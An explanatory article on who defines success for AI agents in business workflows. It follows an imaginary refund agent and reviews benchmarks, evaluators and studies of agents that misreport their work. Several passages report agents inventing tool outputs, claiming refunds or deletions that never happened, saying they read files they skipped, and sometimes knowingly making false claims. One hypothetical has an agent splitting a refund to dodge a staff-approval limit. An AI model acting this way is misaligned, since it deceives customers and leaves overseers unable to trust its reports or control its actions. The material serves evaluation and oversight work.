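# Who defines success and failure for AI agents in organisational workflows

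## What counts as success for an agent, and who has a say in it?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools that read or change other systems. Organisations now give agents work that employees used to do, such as paying refunds, writing reports and changing code. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), a proposal for how companies should build such systems, distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program because an agent receives an objective rather than a call to a fixed procedure, and chooses its own actions within limits of authority, policy and approval. A prompt that summarises a document is not necessarily an agent under this definition, since it may involve no tools or delegated authority.

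An agent's task is usually part of a workflow, the series of steps, divided among people and several computer systems, by which an organisation gets a piece of work done. At some point in the workflow, someone or something has to decide whether the agent's work is good enough. A supervisor might once have done this, but organisations now often leave it to software, sometimes to another copy of the model that did the work.

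An imaginary online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and uses an agent to handle them. For each request, the agent reads the refund policy, checks the order, issues or refuses the refund, and writes to the customer. Under this policy, the retailer refunds unused goods returned within 30 days of delivery, never refunds clearance items, and requires a member of staff to approve any refund above $100.

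### Five meanings of "it worked"

A customer returns an $80 jacket on time and asks for a refund. The agent replies that it has processed the refund, and the customer thanks it and leaves. Someone later checks the billing system and finds that no money has moved. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article on Salesforce's engineering blog, Banerjee imagines a nearly identical case, in which the conversation looks perfect but the invoice is still open because the agent never called the refund tool. Whether the agent succeeded depends on which of five definitions of success one uses.

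| "It worked" because... | Where to look | The $80 jacket |
|---|---|---|
| the agent says so | its last message | yes |
| the database shows a refund | payment records | no |
| the policy allowed what happened | the policy and the record of the agent's steps | no: the policy called for a refund |
| the customer is satisfied | the customer's reply, or a survey | yes, until the bank statement comes |
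| the company is better off | costs, complaints and repeat custom, over months | $80 better off today, probably worse off later |

People who build benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks developers use to compare agents, have had to choose among these senses. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts benchmarks by what determines final acceptance: an answer, an artifact such as a spreadsheet, the state of the environment, or a whole workflow with its intermediate requirements. The agent in the jacket case, for example, could pass a benchmark that scored only its answer but would fail one that checked the payment records.

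Correct records don't prove that an agent succeeded. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state and, where the task calls for particular information, whether the agent's messages include it. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that passing these checks may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids.

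*BizAgentBench* (2026) builds that worry into its definition of success. For task $i$ and an execution history $\tau$ (the sequence of tool calls, events and system states),

$$\text{Success}_i(\tau) = G_i(\tau) \wedge P_i(\tau) \wedge F_i(\tau)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", so that one failed part fails the task. $G$ covers the outcomes that the business asked for, $P$ the rules on how the agent gets there, and $F$ the things it must leave alone. For the jacket, $G$ would require a receipt for an $80 payment to the right customer. $P$ would require that the agent had checked the order before paying. $F$ would catch a mishap that Banerjee also describes, in which the agent refunds the correct invoice and alters another customer's record along the way. The checks also tell an executed action from a mere proposal or approval, so a refund with the status "approved" would not count as money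 paid.

This covers the database and the policy fairly well. It leaves out the customer's opinion and the company's interest, which is reasonable for a program that checks records, but a retailer's agent could then score perfectly while the retailer loses customers. For this reason, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which replaces τ-bench's simulated users with people, surveys them about the agent after the conversation, separately from the database check.

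The company's interest is the hardest of the five to observe, and a company can choose a poor measure of it. Microsoft's guidance on evaluating agents lists fewer support tickets, happier users and a justified investment among the business goals that evaluation should serve. But the number of tickets also falls when customers give up, so fewer tickets don't always mean happier users. When Klarna, a payments company, moved customer-service work to chatbots, they did well on cost, the measure it had weighted most. Its chief executive later said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company had organised this, and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025).

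### Transcripts, outcomes and evaluators

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* ("evals" are evaluations), distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which makes these disagreements easier to state. The transcript is the full record of what an agent said and did during a task. For the jacket, it would include the customer's messages, the policy text the agent looked up, each tool call with its result, any recorded reasoning and the final reply. The outcome is the state of the real system after the agent has finished, whatever the agent says about it. Here that means the payment records, the order's status and everything else the agent could have changed.

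A transcript includes the agent's tool calls as well as the conversation, so a reader who finds no refund call knows that something went wrong. But a refund call does not prove that the customer has the money, because business systems can fail in part. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record but fails to post its comment on the support ticket. Similarly, the retailer's payment provider could accept a refund and reverse it an hour later, after the transcript has ended.

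This leads to two kinds of wrong report. A false success is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the outcome shows it did not. Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The jacket case is an example of both. If the agent had called the refund tool and the provider had reversed the payment unnoticed, the claim would be a false success but not overclaiming.

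An evaluator is the program, model or person that judges a piece of work. Many sources call it a "grader" or "judge". A code check is an evaluator that is an ordinary program, such as a database query that looks for the $80 payment. A model evaluator is a language model. It often works from a rubric, a written list of acceptance criteria that it applies one by one.

In Anthropic's guide, an example evaluation for a refund agent combines several of these. A model evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Code checks whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, sent a confirmation and took no more than ten turns. The example assumes that a refund is due. A request for money back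 on a clearance item would need different criteria, with "no refund" as the correct end state.

A careless evaluator can also go wrong on tasks where the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a τ-bench task in which a traveller wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and, if it is non-refundable, refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that does nothing, and the evaluator passes both. Passing the idle agent is a false pass, which means the evaluator accepts work that does not meet the requirement. Software testers have an older and slightly confusing name for a similar error, *false negative result*, which imbus' glossary defines as a test result that misses a defect.

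Evaluators also reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor, and failed the evaluation as written, though in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the user. An airline might object to a service agent that looks for loopholes in the airline's own policy. Whether the agent succeeded depends on whose success the evaluation should measure, and writing the check more carefully won't settle that.

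### Four decisions that one person used to make

When a customer returns a coat to a small shop, the owner may make four decisions herself. She sets the requirement that customers with a fair complaint get their money back, defines the acceptance criteria for a fair complaint, applies them to the coat, and accepts the result and its consequences when she gives the refund. A retailer that uses an agent can assign each of these decisions to a different person or to a machine.

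Organisations use software to judge agents' work mainly because agents produce more than people can read. If a reviewer needed three minutes for each refund, checking 1,000 refunds a day would take 50 hours, which is more than six people working full time and would use up much of what the agent had saved. Stauber, a senior director at Salesforce, describes the same problem with the agent on the company's help site. About a month after launch, it was handling thousands of conversations a week, and the company built a system in which AI evaluates the agent's responses against three acceptance criteria: relevant, correct and complete. According to Anthropic's guide, having people read transcripts catches subtle problems that automated checks miss, but the method "doesn't scale". When software does most of the judging, though, someone must first write down what it should judge, which a shopkeeper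 never needed to do.

**Stating the requirement.** A requirement is what the organisation needs from the work, in its own words. For the retailer it might be "people with a valid claim get their money within a day, and everyone else gets a polite and correct refusal". A manager would normally state this, but may not know how refunds are handled in practice. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide for developers, says that leadership usually starts such a project because it understands the business impact, while the people now doing the task know the details. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends a small team that mixes technical and domain expertise, and warns against relying on technical staff alone to judge what best serves customers.

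Even a well-chosen team will contain people who want different things. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) presents a simulated workplace for AI managers in which each kind of workflow weights its criteria differently. Legal work gives governance a weight of 35% and speed 10%, finance gives compliance 25–30% and speed 15%, and technology gives quality 25%. These figures are the designers' assumptions, but the retailer would face a similar disagreement. Its finance department will probably mind a wrongly paid refund more, while its customer-service department will probably mind a wrongly refused one more. An agent or its vendor (the company that sells it) could draft the wording that settles this, but someone at the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) still has to confirm that it says what the organisation wants.

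Success can be defined through acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion is a condition that the work must meet to be accepted, stated before anyone judges the work. An example is "The order's delivery date is no more than 30 days before the return". The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, a body that sets qualifications for software testers, specifies acceptance by "a user, customer, or other authorized entity", so a criterion requires someone with the authority to accept the work.

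Anthropic holds that the people closest to the product's requirements and users are best placed to define success, and suggests letting product managers and salespeople contribute test cases. In practice, engineers decide many of the criteria without being asked to. If a retailer allows refunds within 30 days, for example, an engineer may have to decide whether that period ends when the customer posts a jacket or when the warehouse scans it, and whichever reading is coded becomes the retailer's refund policy. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret such edge cases differently.

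The vendor may already have defined success. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its customer-service agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that a resolution occurs when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves frustrated also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom protects the deployer somewhat by reversing the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and by not billing when a procedure the deployer configured fails to complete. Still, the definition depends on what the customer does next. If a customer types "ok thanks" after hearing that a refund is on its way, that counts as a resolution without a separate check of the payment records.

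**Applying the criteria** is the evaluator's job, and the easiest of the four to automate. According to Anthropic, Descript, whose agent edits videos, moved from manual grading to model evaluators, with the product team defining the criteria and people periodically checking the verdicts. These checks are part of calibration, which means comparing an evaluator's verdicts with those of qualified people and correcting for the difference. OpenAI's business guide assigns regular audits of model evaluators to the domain expert.

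The agent can also apply the criteria to its own work, or the deployer can ask a second copy of the same model to do it. Testers have long been wary of this, and ISTQB uses the term "independence of testing" for a separation of responsibilities that encourages objective results. Language models also carry the risk of self-preference bias, a model evaluator's tendency to judge its own or its model family's work too favourably.

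**Accepting the result.** Accepting a result is a separate step from evaluating it. ISTQB defines acceptance testing as testing that enables the authorised entity to determine whether to accept, so the decision stays with that entity. This step is easy to overlook at the retailer because nobody signs off individual refunds. If the retailer pays refunds automatically when the evaluator passes a case, whoever set up that arrangement accepted those refunds in advance, including every one the evaluator wrongly passes.

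That person is most plausibly a manager with authority over the refund budget. A domain expert can advise on the arrangement and an engineer can build it. The vendor bears some of the consequences if its contract says so. An evaluator or an agent can trigger the payment, but neither can repay the $80 or answer the customer's complaint in a way that would matter to the customer. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* defines an enterprise agent as having, among other things, an owner, an evaluation record and a path for escalating cases. *AI Agent Systems* adds that approvals and the segregation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a payment should not also approve it, must hold even when an agent could get round them with another tool. The retailer's agent might pay a $120 refund as two refunds of $60, each below the limit for staff approval. Both would pass every code check on the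 amount of a single refund, and the member of staff who should have decided would never see the case. Legal responsibility would depend on rules and contracts as well as on the retailer's own arrangements.

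## Can an agent's own report that it has finished be trusted?

The easiest way to check whether an agent has finished a task is to read its last message. But if the retailer's system closes a refund request whenever the agent writes that it has paid, the agent is in effect accepting its own work.

An agent's report that it has finished is sometimes plainly false. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts tool-using agents under pressure, one agent ran into login and system errors while trying to return an Amazon order. It invented the tool outputs and return identifiers, then claimed success. Another used up its query quota while clearing out a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. These cases don't show how common false reports are, and any estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

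### Success that the records contradict

For the workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 transcripts from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The transcripts cover eight models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The benchmark's program had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani sorted these by the agent's closing message, using one text pattern for claims of completion ("successfully", "has been") and another for admissions of failure ("unable", "I cannot"). Messages that matched only the first pattern counted as false successes (616 runs), and those that matched only the second counted as honest failures (753). The remaining 361 were ambiguous.

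False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, so this was about one retail conversation in ten. At that rate the refund agent would mislead around 100 customers a day, though ordinary refund requests are probably easier than the benchmark's. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

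In telecom, only 3% of the failures were false successes. The simulated customer there can also check the state of the system, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks with 15 false successes. The refund agent's customers are less able to check its claims, because they can't see the payment until the bank shows it.

The text patterns are crude. For example, "I am sorry for the trouble. Your refund has been processed" matches both and is classed as ambiguous. A person who labelled 200 of the failures agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them, which suggests that the patterns capture the tone of the messages well. But they can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that refunded the wrong item and treated the task as finished.

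A second set of runs does not rely on the patterns. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, an agent can write "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests then check the result. Advani found that the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. These runs come from much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and from two of the four agent designs in the data, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

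### Work that never took place

Overclaiming is easier to establish than false success, because it can be checked against the agent's own transcript. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had read the files they said they had read. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: auditing security, checking infrastructure code, deciding whether a software release should go ahead, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and writing a planning brief from 519 documents. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line products, and the files for each task were short enough for those models to take in all at once.

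To measure what the agents read, the researchers listed the lines unique to each file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the result of a tool call, including a search. Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

Skipping files need not be a fault, because a targeted search can be a sensible way to review code, but the agent's report can mislead readers about how much it read. A model evaluator, given the report and the list of untouched files, sorted the 774 incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and overclaims. In an admission, the agent discloses the gap. Claude Opus 5, for example, read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". In an omission, the agent doesn't mention the gap, but doesn't claim to have read everything either. GPT-5.6-terra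 wrote, truthfully, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. In an overclaim, the agent says it read everything. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading all 240 in full.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

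Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading if it either omits the gap in the agent's review or overclaims. By this measure, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The ranking would be different if only overclaims counted. Grok-4.6 had the lowest overclaiming rate, at 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it left out the gap in another 66%. A manager who relied on a report with such an omission would be just as wrong about what the agent had covered as one who relied on an overclaim.

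Each task contained between one and four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers. Agents that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others, so unread material explains most of the difference, and the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects of all, but their readers had a warning and could check for themselves.

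Many of these agents can delegate reading to subagents, other agents that each take part of the work. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it raised the share of runs that touched every file from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation still reduced the total number of misleading reports because far fewer reviews were incomplete, not because incomplete reviews were more likely to come with a warning.

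The rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers built large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. The model evaluator judged every incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict each time in 91% of cases. That shows consistency, but people might still distinguish omissions from overclaims differently.

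### Reports from real software projects

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. With a language model's help, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that tests or a deployment had succeeded. The figure covers only problems that developers raised, so it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

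Misreporting's share of complaints grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints overall became rarer. Agents may be improving at coding faster than at honest reporting. However, the growth is not statistically significant when editor-based and command-line agents are analysed separately. Some of it may come from the spread of command-line agents, for which misreporting makes up 26.66% of complaints, compared with 20.36% for editor-based agents.

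Finding out how often reports are wrong when nobody has complained requires sampling the reports themselves. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. One author checked each report against the transcript up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

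For the kinds of claim involved, Yang and colleagues used a different sample. They began with the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had found, so the two studies are not independent, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. They could classify 339 claims, some of them under more than one heading:

- Overstated success (69.3%). One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done".
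- Misreported observations (13.3%). An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that 14 were pending.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%), such as presenting an untested guess about a fault as its established cause.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%). An agent called a new release "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version.

Most of these agents had done something real. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by citing a payment to the right customer for last month's order as proof of this month's refund.

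Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught.

An agent can succeed at a task and still report on it inaccurately. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) confirmed between 17 and 55 false completion claims for each of five models, and every model made some of them in runs that passed in full. In some cases, the agent reported that all checks had passed when its own numbers were below the required level.

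### Can an evaluator catch a false report by reading it?

An organisation that doesn't trust the agent's report might ask another language model to read the transcript and decide. Advani tested five models in this role, with five ways of putting the question. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose the evaluator gives each run a score $s$ for how likely it is to be a false success, and someone draws one false success and one genuine success at random. Then

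$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{genuine}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{genuine}})$$

so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best score of any combination on τ²-bench was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached after Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message in place, the same model scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification, so missing information about the requirement was not the main problem.

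Confident closing language seems to have misled the evaluators. Advani compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. All the runs had failed, but every combination tended to rate the admitted failures as more likely to have failed. An agent that said "I'm unable to process this refund" would therefore tend to get a worse mark than one that falsely said the refund had gone through.

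The evaluators scored even lower on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but a low score there does not necessarily mean that an evaluator misjudged the runs. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and the evaluators had to rank false successes above honest failures. An evaluator that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with the same confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Advani got better results from simple text classifiers, programs that learn which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani reports that a person who reviews the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes if a classifier does the ranking, compared with 13% for the best model evaluator.

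The second comparison flatters the classifier. The share of false successes in a test set equals the share flagged, times the fraction of flags that are right, divided by the fraction of false successes caught. For the classifier, half of whose flags were right, that gives

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 0.07$$

or 7%. For the model evaluator the same sum gives about 45%, because Advani had tested it on a deliberately balanced sample. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect evaluator that flags 10% of them can catch only about a fifth. The gap in AUROC is a fairer guide, since AUROC does not depend on the mix.

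At the classifier's rates, the retailer would have about 70 false successes among 1,000 requests. The classifier would flag 100 requests, be right about 50 of them, and miss about 20 false successes. The retailer would also need its own labelled examples. Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70, although 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

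FaithDetector, a newer model evaluator that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, has done much better at a related job. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the earlier transcript using the categories in their classification, and returns a verdict with the evidence. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the same model was given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers who wrote the classification also made the labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors.

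These figures are consistent with Advani's. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. FaithDetector's task is also easier, because the transcript contains the evidence against an overclaim but may not show whether the airline's database ended up in the right state. Advani's limit of 0.65 applies to the models and prompts in that test, not to model evaluators in general. Even a perfect evaluator would miss a refund that the payment provider reversed after the transcript ended.

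### Why agents report work they have not done

Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to succeed, and found that some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. An agent this overconfident would report many failures as successes even if it had no tendency to mislead. Misjudgement could also explain many of the coding cases, in which the agent had made a real change and passed a real test, but concluded more than the test showed.

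That explanation fits the file reviews less well. An agent that has opened one proof can see from its own record that it hasn't opened 240, without making any judgement about quality. Confusion about what subagents had read can't be the main cause either, since 80.7% of incomplete reviews were misleading even when Smyth and colleagues prohibited delegation.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train agents partly by giving high scores to successful attempts. If the evaluator cannot tell a finished task from a convincing report of one, both score highly, and on tedious tasks the report takes much less work. The training tasks may also have been easy enough that agents finished whatever they claimed to finish, and so never learned the difference. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on evaluators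 that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were nonetheless misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Agents may also report success by default. In AppWorld, Advani excluded two agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened. Their runs contain 2,602 reports of success and none of failure. These reports do not reflect any judgement about whether the task succeeded. Default reporting explains the omissions in OverclaimBench less well, because the prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped their review.

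The data can only partly separate these explanations. Simple misjudgement is less likely when the transcript contradicts an agent's plain claim about what it did. But transcripts can't distinguish a habit from a trained preference for looking finished, since both produce the same message. That would require changing the training while keeping the tasks fixed, which none of these studies did. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 48% of the misreporting episodes they studied.

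A false report also does not show that the agent knew it was false. *Trilemma* (2026) provides some direct evidence that agents knowingly make false claims, though in a different setting, where agents deal with one another over who does which task. Of 41 agents that made a false claim, 20 had first acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was false. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models, and it predicted false completion reports somewhat better than model evaluators did. When its score was high, they prompted the agent to review its own history, which cut false reports by 40.6% on average. In many of these cases, the agent evidently had the information it needed for a more accurate report. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the agents intended to deceive.

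The retailer can protect its customers without knowing which explanation is right, because a query to the payment records will reveal the missing $80.

### What a self-report is still good for

An agent's report that it failed deserves more trust than its report that it succeeded. By Advani's counts, in the two AppWorld designs that used both labels, the agent marked 2,014 runs as successes, but 1,425 of them had failed. All 454 runs that it marked as failures had failed. Newer models would surely produce fewer false success labels. The retailer can safely send staff every request that the agent reports as failed. The agent could still give up on refunds that it should have paid, but staff would then see how often this happened.

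Disclosed gaps are useful in the same way. A reader of Claude Opus 5's review knew which proofs nobody had read and could assign someone to read them. The way agents are asked also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they asked agents to look for bugs in their work, but this is still self-assessment and carries the risk of self-preference bias.

A report of success is most useful as a list of things to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim name the item it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For the $80 jacket, the agent would give the order number, the amount and the payment provider's reference, and say whether the provider had confirmed the payment. The retailer's system can then look up the reference before the customer gets the message. This check is necessary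 because the agent with the Amazon return also supplied identifiers.

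## How does a business requirement become a criterion that can be checked?

A payment reference can show that $80 reached the right customer, but not whether the retailer owed the customer that money. To check that, the retailer needs acceptance criteria, and it may have only a manager's instruction to "handle refunds fairly and quickly" to start from.

Many teams start from words like these. Practitioners quoted in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) admitted that some of their most critical concepts were "fluffy", and they had to work out what they were evaluating before they could measure it. "Quickly" becomes measurable once someone picks a number of hours. "Fairly" is harder because it could mean that the agent follows the policy to the letter, that customers with the same facts get the same answer, or that the agent makes an exception for someone who was in hospital on day 30. That exception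 breaks the letter of the policy, so someone at the retailer has to choose which meaning the agent should follow.

### From an instruction to a set of criteria

Choosing is easier with real cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. Teams that wait too long have to infer their criteria from a live system, and by then whatever the agent already does tends to look normal. The retailer's support queue will miss some failures, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but not when it grants one on a clearance item. The retailer should therefore add a random sample of the refunds it has paid.

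Someone then has to write conditions that an evaluator can check. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of developer documentation, contrasts "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" with "The data looks good", and warns that vague criteria produce noisy verdicts. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioners' guide, recommends separate checks on the tool an agent chose, the details it entered, the response it got and the state of the system afterwards. It adds that a valid tool call can still be wrong if the user hadn't approved the action. Anthropic's guide, however, advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw. For refunds, staff must approve a large refund before the money leaves, but the agent can read the policy before or after it reads the order.

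Writing conditions tends to expose holes in the policy itself. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audits a policy by putting four questions to each clause, and the retailer's short policy has trouble with all of them:

- Does the clause cover the situation? The policy doesn't mention gifts, so it is unclear whether the person who received the jacket can claim.
- Does it settle the edge cases? The 30 days could run to the day of posting or to the warehouse scan.
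- Does it combine clearly with other clauses? A customer could exchange a clearance item for an ordinary one and then return that.
- Does it depend on something undefined? "Unused" may or may not include a jacket that the customer wore once around the house.

A clause can also be clear but not what the organisation wants. *PolicyBank* (2026) collects cases in which the answer key of τ-bench contradicts the written policy, and treats the answer key as the better guide to what the company meant. One retail clause lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. Read literally, it stops a customer who receives a broken chair from swapping it for an intact one of the same kind. The refund policy has a similar problem with a clearance lamp that arrives broken.

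The test cases must include some in which the agent should refuse. If every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone gets a perfect score. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with web search in its chatbot, and its team wrote tests both for questions that needed a search and for questions the model should answer from what it already knew. To count a refusal as a pass, the test also needs positive evidence, such as a record that the agent looked up the order. Otherwise an agent that does nothing will pass too, as the idle agent did in τ-bench.

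Each case should have a reference solution, meaning a result known to be correct, for testing the evaluator. For the jacket, this would be the $80 payment, the updated order and an acceptable message. If the evaluator rejects it, either the criteria or the code that implements them is wrong. Anthropic adds that when a capable model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

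In the last test, two experienced refund clerks independently judge the same cases by the written criteria. Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict and could do the task themselves. If the clerks disagree about a jacket with no tags, the criterion for "unused" needs another sentence. Even when they agree, they may be relying on a shared habit the manager doesn't know about, so the manager should also read some of those cases.

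The retailer might end up with something like this:

| Requirement | Acceptance criterion | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, claim valid | If the warehouse recorded the item as unused, it was not on clearance and the customer posted it within 30 days of delivery, the payment provider confirms one refund of the price paid | Code check |
| Fair, claim not valid | No money moves, the agent has looked up the order, and the reply names the rule that applies | Code check, plus a model evaluator for the reply |
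| Fair, large refund | If refunds on one order total more than $100, staff approved before the payment that crossed the limit | Code check |
| Quick | The customer has a confirmed payment or a refusal within 24 hours of asking | Code check |
| Clear | The reply states the decision and, if the claim is valid, the amount and when it will arrive | Model evaluator |
| Nothing else disturbed | No other customer's records change | Code check |

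Several decisions in this table were not in the manager's instruction: the posting date counts, the warehouse decides what is unused, and the $100 limit applies to an order instead of a single payment. Separate criteria make a fall in quality easier to trace. Microsoft contrasts complaints such as "Something feels off" with a finding that policy accuracy fell to 90% because the agent was retrieving outdated documents.

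Someone must also decide how the criteria combine. According to Anthropic, an evaluation can require every check to pass, add up weighted scores, or mix the two, and partial credit is useful because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. This helps engineers improve the agent, but the customer doesn't get the refund in either case. A refund should therefore be accepted as complete only if it meets every payment criterion, and a kind reply shouldn't make up for an unpaid $80.

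### How often does the agent have to be right?

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and get an identical one wrong on Tuesday. The requirement therefore has to include reliability. Two measures are in common use. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

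Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of $0.75^3$, or about 42%.

A high pass@k is useful when someone can discard the failed attempts. A programmer can let an agent try a fix three times and keep the version that works. The retailer can't do this with refunds, because the money has gone by the time anyone notices a wrong payment. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same behaviour every time.

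Consistency is also part of what "fairly" means. Suppose two customers return the same jacket on the same day, and the agent is right 75% of the time on such cases. Both customers get the correct answer in 56% of such pairs, and only one does in 37.5%. That difference in treatment is hard to defend to the customer who got the wrong answer.

The figure for a whole set of tasks is an average, as *CAST* (2026) explains, and can't be found by cubing the overall success rate. If an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another, its mean success rate is 75%, but its average pass^3 is $(1 + 0.125)/2$, or about 56%. Nor does anyone know $p$ exactly. Testers estimate pass^k for a task from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, by asking what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains only successes:

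$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

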